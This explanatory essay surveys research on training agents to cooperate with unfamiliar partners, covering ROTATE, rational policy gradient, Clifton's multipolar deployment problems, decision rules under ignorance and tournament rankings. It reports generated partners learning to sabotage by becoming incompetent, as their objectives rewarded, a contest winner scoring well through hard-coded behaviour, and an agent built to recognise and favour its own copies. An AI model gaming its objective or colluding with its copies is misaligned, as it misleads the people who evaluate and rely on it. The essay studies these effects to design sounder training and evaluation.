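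Suppose the robot earns 100 with its best response and, before it learns to stop, 40 with the agent. If stopping cuts its return with the agent to 0, regret rises from 60 to 100. The return with the best response stays at 100, because that partner never triggers the stop. With a weight of 3 on that return, the robot's score rises from 360 to 400, and with a weight of 1,000 it would also rise by 40. Raising the weight can't remove this incentive, because stopping doesn't lower the robot's return in the games where the generator measures its competence.

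In the paper's terms, an objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher by becoming incompetent in situations it reaches with the agent. The definition concerns the objective because the behaviour alone is ambiguous, since the robot might equally have learned to stop from a safety rule. A low score with the agent isn't sabotage if some other partner could take over from the same situation and do well. The original partner then just has a different way of working, which the agent is supposed to learn.

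The agent could in principle learn to keep clear of the robot. But after its first mistake, it gets no reward no matter what it tries, so it learns little about what would have worked.

Sabotage and honest incompatibility can produce the same low scores. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) separates them by adding a boundary that ends the game when an agent crosses it, then counting how often games between mismatched partners end early.

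### Testing competence in the middle of a game

*ROTATE* closes the loophole by measuring competence from situations that arise during play. The partner and the agent play for a while, then the best response takes the agent's place and the generator records what the new pair earns from there. If the robot has already stopped, the new pair earns nothing, so the robot loses its reward for competence in those situations. Stopping also adds no regret there, because the best response can do no better than the agent.

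The generator also puts the agent into situations that the partner normally reaches with its best response. This discourages secret handshakes, in which a partner waits for an opening signal and then cooperates with anyone. An agent placed in the game after the signal would do well, so such a partner would produce little regret.

For a situation $s$, let $R_s$ be the regret from that point on and $U_s$ the return with the best response. The full objective is

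$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{both}}[R_s] + \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[U_s] + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{BR}}[U_s]$$

The subscripts give the source of the situations: games with the agent, games with the best response, or an equal mix of the two. With a total weight of $\Lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, a second theorem gives a floor of

$$\frac{\Lambda U_{\max} + 2U_{\min}}{\Lambda + 2}$$

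where both extremes are now averages over situations. If they are again 100 and 0, a floor of 75 needs a total weight of 6. The floor applies to the partner's average competence across the situations it reaches. A partner could meet it with 100 in three quarters of them and 0 in the rest, so some sabotage can survive.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a five-round version of the heads-or-tails game with a third action that subtracts 1 from both players' scores and ends the game. When the generator maximised regret from the start of the game only, the partner was almost certain to choose that action in over a third of the 341 possible situations. With a competence weight of 5 added, the average probability of that action was 0.21. With the per-situation objective, $\lambda_1 = 3$ alone reduced it to zero, while $\lambda_2 = 5$ alone left it at 0.08. $\lambda_1$ works better because it applies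 to the situations that a saboteur ruins.

### Foraging and cooking with held-out partners

The agent's own training is less adversarial than the minimax formula suggests, because the agent practises equally often with every partner generated so far and so improves its average performance across them. Wang and colleagues avoid concentrating on the worst partner because the agent could get stuck trying to reduce regret it can't remove, as in the T-shaped mazes. The adversarial part of training comes from the generator, which can reproduce any habit the agent still handles badly.

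The *ROTATE* experiments used the five standard Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging, where two players on a small grid collect three items of food and have to lift each one together. Each task had 9 to 13 held-out partners. Some came from self-play, some from a method that trains partners to work well with one teammate and badly with others, and some were programmed by hand, such as a cook that only fetches onions.

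The comparison covered six other methods. Three of them matter most here:

- Minimax Return uses a similar training loop, but its generator simply minimises the agent's return.
- PAIRED trains the agent, the partner and the best response together, and measures regret only from the start of the game.
- CoMeDi builds a population of partners that work badly with one another, with a safeguard against sabotage, and then trains an agent on it.

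The paper mainly measures the average score over the held-out partners, but it also reports the score with the worst of them. In the table, average scores are the percentage of food collected or the points from soup, and worst scores are fractions of the best return any tested policy achieved with the same partner.

| Task | Average, *ROTATE* | Average, best other method | Worst, *ROTATE* | Worst, best other method |
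|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 (CoMeDi) | 0.79 | 0.78 (CoMeDi) |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 (CoMeDi) | 0.34 | 0.28 (Minimax Return) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 (Minimax Return) | 0.56 | 0.64 (Minimax Return) |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 75.3 (PAIRED) | 0.39 | 0.38 (PAIRED) |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 (CoMeDi) | 0.42 | 0.33 (PAIRED) |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 (CoMeDi) | 0.47 | 0.43 (BRDiv) |

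*ROTATE* leads on both measures in five of the six tasks, though its lead with the worst partner is within the margin of error in foraging, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. It stands out for its consistency, since each of the other methods does badly in at least one task. CoMeDi's worst score is 0.24 in Counter Circuit, and Minimax Return's is 0.15 in foraging. Even so, *ROTATE*'s worst score in Cramped Room is 0.34, which means that with one ordinary partner the agent gets only about a third of the return it could have achieved.

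Asymmetric Advantages is the exception because each cook there has everything needed to make soup alone. A hostile partner can't push the agent's return to zero, so the agent learns to cook by itself when trained against one. In foraging and Forced Coordination, where the agent can achieve nothing alone, the same training produces the lowest average of all seven methods. Training against a purely hostile partner is useful only when the agent can earn some return without help.

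Removing parts of *ROTATE* gives mixed support for the theory. Without the store of earlier partners, the agent does worse in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Measuring regret only from the start, with no weight on competence, also lowers the score in the other five tasks. But adding the simple start-of-game weight recovers part of the loss in four of the six, so the loophole matters less in these kitchens than in the heads-or-tails game. In Counter Circuit, moderate competence weights give higher scores with new partners than the strongest weights do, apparently because the agent learns less from very cooperative partners.

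Wang and colleagues also examined the partners in Counter Circuit and found seven working styles, including passing onions over the counter and always walking clockwise, but no blocking or hoarding. When they made the best response act more and more randomly, the team's return declined gradually, without the sudden drop that a missed handshake would cause.

The floor failed in places. Two of the 30 foraging partners never did anything useful. The theorem covers only partners that maximise the objective, and these two had evidently not been trained to that point. In Asymmetric Advantages, the measured regret stayed negative after the eighth cycle, so the supposed best response was doing worse than the agent.

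Later results in *JaxAHT*, whose team includes *ROTATE*'s first author, suggest that *ROTATE*'s lead is smaller than it looks. The three strongest methods in *JaxAHT* were *ROTATE*, CoMeDi and the method of Strouse and colleagues, and each came first on at least one task. The original comparison tuned its methods less thoroughly, trying 15 random settings after some tuning by hand.

### Partners that are rational for some team

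*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) restricts the adversary differently, requiring its policy to be a best response to at least one policy that the other player might follow. In one of the paper's games, the partner has an action that gives both players a payoff of −1 whatever the agent does. An unrestricted adversary always chooses it, so every agent has a guaranteed value of −1. The restriction rules out that action because it is never a best response, and an agent that mixes its two actions evenly is then guaranteed 0.5.

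To enforce the restriction, Lauffer and colleagues add a third player called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to maximize its reward with the manipulator, while the manipulator adjusts its play so that the adversary learns habits that work badly with the agent under test. They discard the manipulator after training. They have no proof that this method always produces rational partners, and calculating how the manipulator affects the adversary's learning slows training.

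In Cramped Room, the method found a weakness in a self-play agent that earned 240 when paired with itself. With a rational adversary, the agent earned 4.6, less than one soup every four games. The agent's play depended on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, and the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise. Going anticlockwise is sensible, and a human partner could easily do it.

The researchers also used their method to train populations of partners with different habits. In Cramped Room, CoMeDi's partners scored 220 with themselves but 2 with one another because they stood in front of the plates to stop each other serving. The gap is therefore not evidence of varied habits. Partners trained with the rationality restriction scored 240 both with themselves and with one another, so this kitchen may contain few habits that are truly incompatible.

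Another test used a game in which two agents earn a reward for presenting coins of the same colour, but neither can see where the other is. The table gives each agent's average reward at the end of training and against three kinds of adversary. The last three agents in the table trained with versions of the rational method.

| Agent | In training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational, lowers reward | Rational, raises regret |
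|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diverse population | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Reward-lowering adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-raising adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary can refuse to collect coins, so every agent scores 0 against it and can't be ranked. The two rational adversaries do separate the agents, but in opposite orders. Self-play scores very well against the adversary that tries to lower its reward and very poorly against the one that tries to raise its regret, because the first adversary failed to find its weakness. Each score is therefore only an upper bound on the agent's guarantee against rational partners. A fair ranking would use the lower of the two scores, which ranks the agent in the last row highest.

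Rationality and competence exclude different partners. Lauffer and colleagues' paper includes this common-payoff game:

| | Partner C | Partner D | Partner E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

D is always worse than C, so a rational partner never plays it, and the agent can guarantee 0.5 against the other moves. But D earns 0.9 with an agent that plays A, so it passes any competence floor up to 0.9, and admitting it cuts the best guarantee to about 0.31. If the agent plays B, D causes a regret of 1.9 and C a regret of 1, so under the start-of-game objective above, the generator chooses D unless its competence weight is at least 9. Checking later situations doesn't help, because the game has only one move.

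The rationality test can also be too strict. In another of the paper's games, the agent plays A or B and its partner plays C, D or E. C yields 0.9 with A and 0 with B, D yields 0 with A and 0.9 with B, and E yields 1 with either. Only E is rational, so an agent that always plays A is guaranteed 1 against rational partners, but it gets 0 with a partner who habitually plays D. A person with a slightly inefficient routine resembles that partner, and a competence floor of 0.9 would keep such people in the set.

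Requiring the partner to be rational does not rule out all sabotage. Wang and colleagues point out that the robot chef is a best response to a cook who always stays out of its way, yet it ruins the kitchen for everyone else.

Outside cooperative games, requiring the partner to be rational may not change the worst case. In a zero-sum game, the most damaging opponent already plays a best response to the agent. In chicken, daring is the best response to a player who yields, so a rational adversary dares and the agent still has to yield.

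### Partners below the floor

An agent's worst regret over competent partners does not limit how much it can lose with other partners, some of which are harmless. For example, a real kitchen robot might well have a safety stop, and an agent working beside it should learn to keep its distance. *ROTATE*'s final objective discourages the generator from producing such a partner, because nobody can cook once the robot has stopped.

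Other excluded partners are hostile. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) observe in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* that little research on ad hoc teamwork allows for adversaries, although deployed agents are exposed to people who want to subvert them. A compromised teammate has good reason to create situations from which no partner could recover. *ROTATE* removes the training partners' incentive to create such situations, which helps the agent learn to cooperate but gives it little practice at limiting the damage.

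It is also hard to say exactly which partners meet the floor. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues tune the two competence weights for each task, with totals between 6 and 20, rather than choosing $K$. If the worst return is 0, the second theorem then gives an average floor of between 75% and 91% of the best return. A designer can't easily tell from that range which people or programs the agent will be safe with.

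Raising the floor increases the guarantee $K - r$ but shrinks the set of partners it covers. A designer who expects an occasional saboteur could let the agent fall back on its maximin policy, as Powers and colleagues do in repeated games. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent would then cook alone at a decent rate. In Forced Coordination, the maximin value is zero, so the fallback would not help.

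## Two developers whose agents will meet

So far one designer has chosen both the agent and the partners it trains with. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) considers two developers who build their agents separately and release them into the same world. Neither can train the other's agent, and each knows the other has the same problem.

The model treats the release as a game between the developers. Each developer chooses a learning algorithm, which is a rule that turns everything the agent has observed into its next action. The agents then act for their developers indefinitely. Each agent has exactly the same goals as its developer, so any bad outcome comes from how the agents interact. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) calls two algorithms a learning equilibrium if neither developer would gain by releasing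 a different one.

### Chicken with unequal stakes

Clifton's example is a repeated game of Chicken. The first agent gets 5 when it dares and its partner yields, and −1.5 when it yields to a daring partner. The second agent gets 2 and −1 in the same two situations. These payoffs follow from the averages Clifton reports. If both dare, they crash, and each gets less than it would have by yielding.

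The first agent can secure −1.5 by always yielding, and the second can secure −1 the same way. Many equilibria give both agents more. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, implies that almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives both agents at least their security levels. Each agent follows the pattern and punishes any departure by daring for many rounds. If the agents take turns yielding, they average 1.75 and 0.5. If the first yields twelve times for every seven times the second does, both average about 0.9.

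Suppose the first developer's agent expects to take turns, and the second developer's expects the twelve-to-seven pattern. The two policies belong to different equilibria. Eventually both agents dare in the same round, each treats the other as having broken the pattern, and both start punishing. Their average payoffs can then fall below −1.5 and −1, which they could have secured by always yielding. Testing either agent with its own training partners wouldn't reveal the problem, and Clifton concludes that testing one agent's safety in isolation isn't enough.

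Letting the agents see each other's policies doesn't reliably help. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), agents that could see each other's policies and accounted for each other's learning cooperated reliably in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But in Chicken, each tried to steer the other towards its own preferred equilibrium, and they sometimes reached the worst outcome.

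Developers who can talk beforehand might agree on a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both sides together. Clifton and Riché's algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, learns a policy that maximises the agreed score. It uses a statistical test to check whether the partner's actions fit the same kind of learning, and punishes the partner for one episode if they don't. Two copies learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a small coin-collecting game. The algorithm also maintained cooperation with an exploiter that simulated this test and tried to defect only when the test would not detect it. This is a harder trial than self-play, but it covers only one exploiter.

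The choice of formula matters a great deal in Clifton's game. Among patterns in which exactly one agent yields, the total payoff is highest when the second agent yields every time, which gives the first agent 5 and the second −1. Equal payoffs require the twelve-to-seven pattern. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) identifies disagreements over which formula to use as an important obstacle in asymmetric bargaining problems. It finds that agents do better if they can play by more than one norm, depending on the circumstances.

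### Different priors and a threat

Two agents can also do badly because they hold different beliefs. In another of Clifton's examples, a threatener demands resources from a target and threatens an action that would harm both. Some threateners can bind themselves to carry out the threat, while others are bluffing, and the target doesn't know which kind it has met.

Let giving in cost the target $g$, and let the threat cost it $d$ if the threatener carries it out. The target gives in if it thinks the chance of a binding threat is above $g/d$. A threatener that can bind itself makes the threat only if it expects the target to give in, so it has to estimate the target's belief. If $p$ is the target's actual belief and $\hat{p}$ is the threatener's estimate of it, the threatener ends up carrying out the threat when

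$$p < \frac{g}{d} < \hat{p}$$

With losses of 2 and 10, the cut-off is 20%. A threatener that estimates the target's belief at 30% makes the threat. If the belief is actually 10%, the target refuses, and both get the worst outcome. With a shared prior, $p$ and $\hat{p}$ are equal, so the threatener makes the threat only when the target will give in.

Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on a measure of how well beliefs fit the data both agents have seen. In high-stakes encounters, both agents would then use the belief that fits best as their shared prior. They can't simply average the beliefs they report, since the target gains by understating its own.

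Uncertainty about payoffs sometimes eliminates multiple equilibria. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, give conditions under which Chicken has only one equilibrium when neither player is sure of the other's payoffs. But Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, find that the war of attrition, a related game in which two sides hold out until one gives way, generically has a continuum of equilibria even when both sides have private information.

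### Whether each side can have beliefs about the other

Rohin Shah summarised Clifton's post in the Alignment Newsletter and preferred a simpler diagnosis. He thought the main difficulty was that an agent's best policy depends strongly on who its partner is, which the agent may not know. If it guesses wrong, it can do arbitrarily badly. On this view, choosing an equilibrium and choosing a prior are two parts of the same problem.

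Shah also argued in his draft that the two agents can't both have well-formed beliefs about each other. If A has beliefs about B, and B's beliefs are partly about A, then A seems to need beliefs about itself, which he considered impossible. Michael Dennis replied in the comments that game theorists avoid this problem with a standard method. They start from a set of possible worlds, each of which specifies the state of the world and the contents of every agent's memory. An agent that assigns probabilities to those worlds automatically has beliefs about the other's beliefs. Shah removed the argument before publication.

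Clifton agreed with Dennis but pointed out that the usual solution assumes a common prior, which somebody has to choose. In the discussion under *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Dennis answered that the agents need to agree only on the set of possibilities. Their beliefs about each other's beliefs are then well defined at every level, even if their priors differ.

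Dennis is right about this, but well-defined beliefs can still be wrong. The threatener's estimate of 30% was a coherent belief about a belief, and it led to disaster. A developer who wants to maximise expected payoff needs a roughly accurate prior, and the other developer's choices may depend on what they expect the first developer to do.

### Why a developer might prefer the guarantee

One reason to rank agents by their worst case is that a developer may lack a defensible prior about its agent's partner. A poker program's designer can look at thousands of past opponents, but a developer may have no record of how an unreleased agent behaves. Developers are rarely completely ignorant, however, because the other developer also wants to avoid a crash, which makes some partners much more likely than others.

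Irreversible losses are also an argument for using the worst case, though a weak one unless the prior is uncertain, because an expected-payoff calculation can already give such losses very large negative payoffs. Suppose a trusting policy earns 1 more than a cautious one with ordinary partners and 1,000 less with a saboteur. The trusting policy has the higher expected payoff only if fewer than one partner in 1,001 is a saboteur. A developer might reasonably believe saboteurs are rare without being able to tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 5,000, and the expected-payoff ranking depends on that difference.

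Partners may also adapt to exploit the agent, as people did once the weakness in KataGo was known. But a partner that adapts for its own benefit isn't always the one that hurts the agent most. The table gives the first agent's long-run average payoff in Clifton's game, assuming the best-responding partner knows the agent's policy.

| First agent's policy | Partner best-responds | Partner always dares |
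|---|---|---|
| Always yields | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Takes turns and punishes by daring | 1.75 | Below −1.5 |
| Always dares | 5 | Below −1.5 |

An agent that always yields has the best guarantee, but it gives its partner a reason to dare, as in Powers and colleagues' example. Similarly, a target that protects itself against the worst case always gives in to threats, losing 2 rather than risking a loss of 10, so a threatener gains by threatening it even when bluffing. Ranking agents by how well they do with a best-responding partner instead favours the agent that always dares, and if both developers choose that agent, their agents crash in every round.

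### Wald's rule and Savage's rule

Decision theorists have studied worst-case ranking as a general rule for choosing without probabilities. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, the statistician Abraham Wald adapted von Neumann's maximin idea by replacing the opponent with Nature. Wald's rule ranks each option by its lowest payoff over the possible states of the world. Here the states are partners, so Wald's rule ranks policies by guaranteed value. Savage's rule ranks them by maximum regret. The two rules can disagree, as the first section's comparison showed, and they respond differently to a new option.

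Suppose a developer has to rank two finished agents, A and B, and then a third, C, becomes available. There are two possible partners.

| Agent | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Lowest payoff | Maximum regret, A and B only | Maximum regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | – | 8 |

With only A and B available, regret favours A. B misses 6 with Partner 1, while A misses only 4 with Partner 2. Once C is available, the best result with Partner 2 rises from 4 to 10, so A's regret there rises to 10 and B becomes the best choice. The developer doesn't choose C, but its arrival reverses the order of the other two. Maximin prefers B to A both times, because an agent's lowest payoff doesn't depend on the alternatives. (If the developer can choose between agents at random, the best guarantee comes from mixing A with B at first and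 A with C afterwards. The order of the old options still doesn't change.)

A defender of regret can say that C was informative because it showed that a payoff of 10 was possible with Partner 2. The reversal also depends on measuring regret against a short list of options. Previous sections defined regret against the best response among all possible policies, and building another agent doesn't change that standard. But in practice, testers often estimate the best response from the agents they have. For example, the worst-partner scores in *ROTATE* are fractions of the best return any tested policy achieved, so adding a policy to the test could change them.

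### Milnor's conditions

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by listing conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy and checking which rules satisfy them. Three of the conditions separate the main candidates, which are the rules of Wald, Savage, Laplace and Hurwicz. Laplace's rule treats every state as equally likely and maximises the expected payoff. Hurwicz's rule weighs each option's worst payoff against its best.

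| Condition | Wald | Savage | Laplace | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option doesn't change the order of the old ones | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bonus that every option receives in one state doesn't change the order | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Splitting a state into two identical ones doesn't change the order | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Maximin fails the second condition, as the bonus of 100 in the first section showed. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) gives an example in which Laplace's rule fails the third. One option pays 8 or 2 and another pays 1 or 7, so with equal probabilities they average 5 and 4. If the second state is counted as two states, the averages become 4 and 5. Similarly, when a developer averages over a list of test partners, adding a near-copy of one partner can change which agent looks best, though not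 which agent has the best guarantee.

No rule can satisfy everything one might want. Gustafsson proves this with three policies, here called P, Q and R. Start with two partners. P pays 2 with the first and 1 with the second, and Q pays 1 and 2. If nothing suggests that either partner is more likely, the policies are equally good. Now count the second partner as two partners and add R:

| Policy | Partner 1 | Partner 2a | Partner 2b |
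|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If neither the split nor the new option matters, P and Q are still equally good. Q and R are also equally good, because each yields 2 with two partners and 1 with the third. So P and R must be equally good. But R never yields less than P, and it yields more with Partner 2a.

This conclusion holds under maximin, since all three policies guarantee 1. Villin and colleagues found the same weakness in the prisoner's dilemma, where their maximin agent never learned how to respond to a cooperator. Breaking ties in favour of R means giving up another condition. Leximin, which compares the second-lowest payoffs when the lowest are equal, depends on how one counts the partners.

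Researchers disagree about which condition to drop. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) treat the condition about new options as particularly important and favour Laplace's rule. For a developer who expects competitors to keep releasing agents, that condition is also a reason not to use regret, but using Laplace's rule requires a sensible way to count partners that don't yet exist.

### When the conditions lead to maximin

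Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that Milnor's approach leaves maximin as the only acceptable rule, provided that the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. They keep the conditions that maximin satisfies, including the one about new options. They also require that two options keep the same order if, with some fixed probability, the same sure payoff replaces the result of either.

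The argument fails if the possible payoffs in the two states don't overlap. In one of their examples, the first option yields 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good state, while the second yields 1 and 10. Suppose the only possible payoffs in the bad state are 0 and 1, and every payoff in the good state is at least 10. Maximin then depends only on the bad state and selects the second option, which gives up 10 in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. A rule that depends only on the good state selects the first option, and it also satisfies all of Milnor's conditions for maximin.

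If an agent can never score more than 1 with one partner and never less than 10 with another, Milnor's conditions don't justify letting its scores with the first partner determine the ranking. A developer may still care most about that partner, but has to argue for it on other grounds.

Puppe and Schlag also consider a firm that has to set a price without knowing its rival's. Prices run from 0 to 4, each unit costs 1 to produce, and a single customer will pay up to 4. The rival might charge 0 and win the customer, so the most profit the firm can guarantee is 0. Prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all guarantee this, so maximin gives no reason to choose one over another. Under minimax regret, the firm charges 3, and its profit is never more than 1/2 below the best possible.

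Nehama calls Wald's rule too coarse for games in which a player has no basis for any belief about the others' preferences. His refinement, MINthenMAX, ranks options by their worst outcome and breaks ties by their best. In the pricing example it also selects 3, which earns a profit of 2 if the rival charges 4. But the tie-breaker depends only on extreme cases, so the rule can still fail to select an option that does better with most partners.

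### A set of priors

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that lies between using one prior and using none. The agent starts with a set $P$ of priors it considers reasonable, and chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\beta \in P} \sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi, \sigma)$$

This rule is ordinary expected-payoff maximisation if $P$ contains a single prior, and maximin if $P$ contains every possible prior. Puppe and Schlag note that Hayashi has proposed a similar rule for regret.

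In the A/B game from the first section (A yields 10 with X and 0 with Y, B yields 4 and 6), A has the higher expected payoff when X is more likely than Y. An agent that puts the probability of X between 70% and 90% plays A and expects at least 7. If its range is 10% to 40%, it plays B and expects at least 5.2. If its range is 40% to 90%, it plays the maximin mix and expects 5. So in this game the agent can choose without a precise estimate, and it needs the guarantee only if it can't tell from its evidence which partner is more likely.

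For the two developers, $P$ could exclude partners that crash for no reason while leaving open which reasonable pattern the other developer chose. Agreeing on $P$ should be easier than agreeing on one prior, but they still have to decide what to exclude, and the guarantee fails if the true frequencies lie outside $P$.

### The Bayesian objections

John Harsanyi, an economist who did much to develop the theory of games with private information, argued that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic. In a 1975 article, he imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Someone following maximin would have to turn down the Chicago job because the plane there might crash, however unlikely that is.

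The example is a weaker objection to the guaranteed value as defined here, because a plane crash is a chance event and the worst case is taken only over possible partners. Harsanyi's objection still applies to a developer who has good evidence about likely partners and ignores it.

Daniel Ellsberg objected to maximin in zero-sum games, where it seems most suitable. In *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956), he argued that the rule suits a player who would rather not be in the game and mainly wants to limit losses. A player with some idea of what the opponent will do may prefer to act on it. The agent that always yields in Chicken is a reluctant duelist in this sense. *A Neo2 Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* supports the rule by deriving the maxmin value from conditions on a player's preferences, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler did for their rule.

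A Bayesian can also point out that a maximin policy is usually the best policy for some prior, such as the even chance of X and Y in the A/B game. The agent that always yields in Chicken behaves as if its partner were certain to dare. On this view, anyone who uses maximin still relies on a prior, but hasn't checked it against the evidence.

The implied prior also changes with the payoffs. Adding a bonus of 100 with Y moves it from an even chance to certainty that the partner is X, although the agent has learned nothing about its partner. This change makes little sense as a belief about an indifferent world, but more sense if the partner chooses its behaviour after looking at the payoffs, as a hostile partner would.

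Optimality for some prior is also a very weak reason to choose a strategy. A comment under *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* notes that in an infinitely repeated game, almost any strategy is optimal for some belief about the partner, so a developer still needs a reason to adopt that belief.

### What caution costs with a trustworthy partner

Caution can lower an agent's payoff even when the evidence about its partner is good. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies agents that each play twice, first when young with an old partner and then when old with a young one. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets $b$, which is more than 1, and the cooperator loses $\ell$, a private amount between 0 and 1 that varies from agent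 to agent.

A young agent that defects against a cooperator gets a mark on its record, which its next partner sees. Honest agents, a share $\pi$ of the population, cooperate with anyone whose record is clear and defect against anyone with a mark. The rest are strategic. They may cooperate when young to keep a clear record, but they always defect when old because they will have no more partners.

Let $b = 1.5$ and $\pi = 0.6$. In the only equilibrium, every strategic young agent cooperates with a partner whose record is clear. The young agent's two-period payoffs are these:

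| | Old partner honest | Old partner strategic | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2.5 | $1.5 - \ell$ | $2.1 - 0.4\ell$ |
| Defect | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff even for an agent with $\ell = 1$. But Li and Lukyanov prove that an agent that judges each action by the worst type of partner always defects. The worst partner is strategic. Against that partner, cooperating loses the agent $\ell$ and brings no benefit, because mutual defection leaves no mark. Even a loss of 0.001 makes the agent defect, although cooperating with an honest partner would earn it one unit more.

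If all strategic agents reason this way, they also lose the cooperation they would have received when old. Under Li and Lukyanov's formulas, a strategic agent's average payoff over both periods falls from 1.9 to 1.26, and the share of young agents that cooperate falls from 100% to about 46%.

The other rules do better here. An agent that minimises its maximum regret cooperates, because defecting risks a regret of 1 if the partner is honest, while cooperating risks a regret of only $\ell$. An agent that uses a set of priors and has $\ell = 0.5$ cooperates as long as it is sure that at least a third of partners with clear records are honest, even if it doesn't know that the true figure is 60%.

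Using expected payoffs doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If $b$ rises to 3, the same population has one equilibrium in which every strategic young agent cooperates with clear partners and another in which none does. The agents' best responses lead to the first equilibrium if they start out expecting more than about 24% of strategic young agents to cooperate, and to the second otherwise.

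## Ranking agents in tournaments with unfamiliar co-players

Contest organisers have to choose between averages and worst cases when they rank entrants. A contest produces a table of scores with a row for each entrant and a column for each group of co-players. Organisers usually rank entrants by the average of each row, much as one event in the poker competition did. The ranking then depends on how many co-players of each kind the organisers included, just as Laplace's rule depends on how one counts the states.

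### Averages over strangers in Melting Pot

Melting Pot, the collection of games that supplied Villin and colleagues' kitchens, includes a standard procedure for testing agents with unfamiliar players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes over 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios. Developers may train a group of agents in a game for as long as they like. The test then mixes those agents with background players they have never met. In "resident" scenarios the tested agents are the majority, which shows whether their way of cooperating still works with a few outsiders present. In "visitor" scenarios they are the minority and often have to adopt the background players' conventions.

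The score is the average payoff of the tested agents alone, as in Villin and colleagues' experiments. This rule comes from the original paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Adding up everyone's payoffs would fail in zero-sum games, where the total is always zero. But the rule lets an agent score well by exploiting the strangers, so Agapiou and colleagues suggest tracking the strangers' payoffs as a secondary measure.

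A contest based on Melting Pot attracted 23 teams and tested their entries in 51 held-out scenarios. Since the games pay on different scales, the organisers rescaled each score using a set of baseline agents:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{worst baseline}}{\text{best baseline} - \text{worst baseline}}$$

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later analysed which scenarios the entries did well in. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. The winner had used hard-coded behaviour tailored to particular games. An entry could therefore get a high average in a contest meant to measure cooperation partly by doing well in the scenarios that required little of it.

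### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest that adapted this procedure to language-model agents. The agents acted out situations in text, while a program called the game master decided what happened after each action. There were five settings:

- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
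- Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may turn out to be closed.
- Workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, wages rise for everyone, but anyone who keeps working earns that day's pay.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, which the organisers tested in 14 new scenarios, again as residents and as visitors. Some teams designed their agents for this format. Secret AIgent, for example, tried to recognise copies of itself and cooperate with them, which can help in resident scenarios because copies are the majority there.

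The organisers rescaled scores so that 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest possible in each scenario. The average score was 0.426, and only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024 that is far weaker than current models, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The contest is more useful for comparing ranking methods, because Smith and colleagues ranked the same results in several ways.

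### Elo and the voting rules

Their main method was Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each entrant $i$ gets a rating $r_i$, and the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

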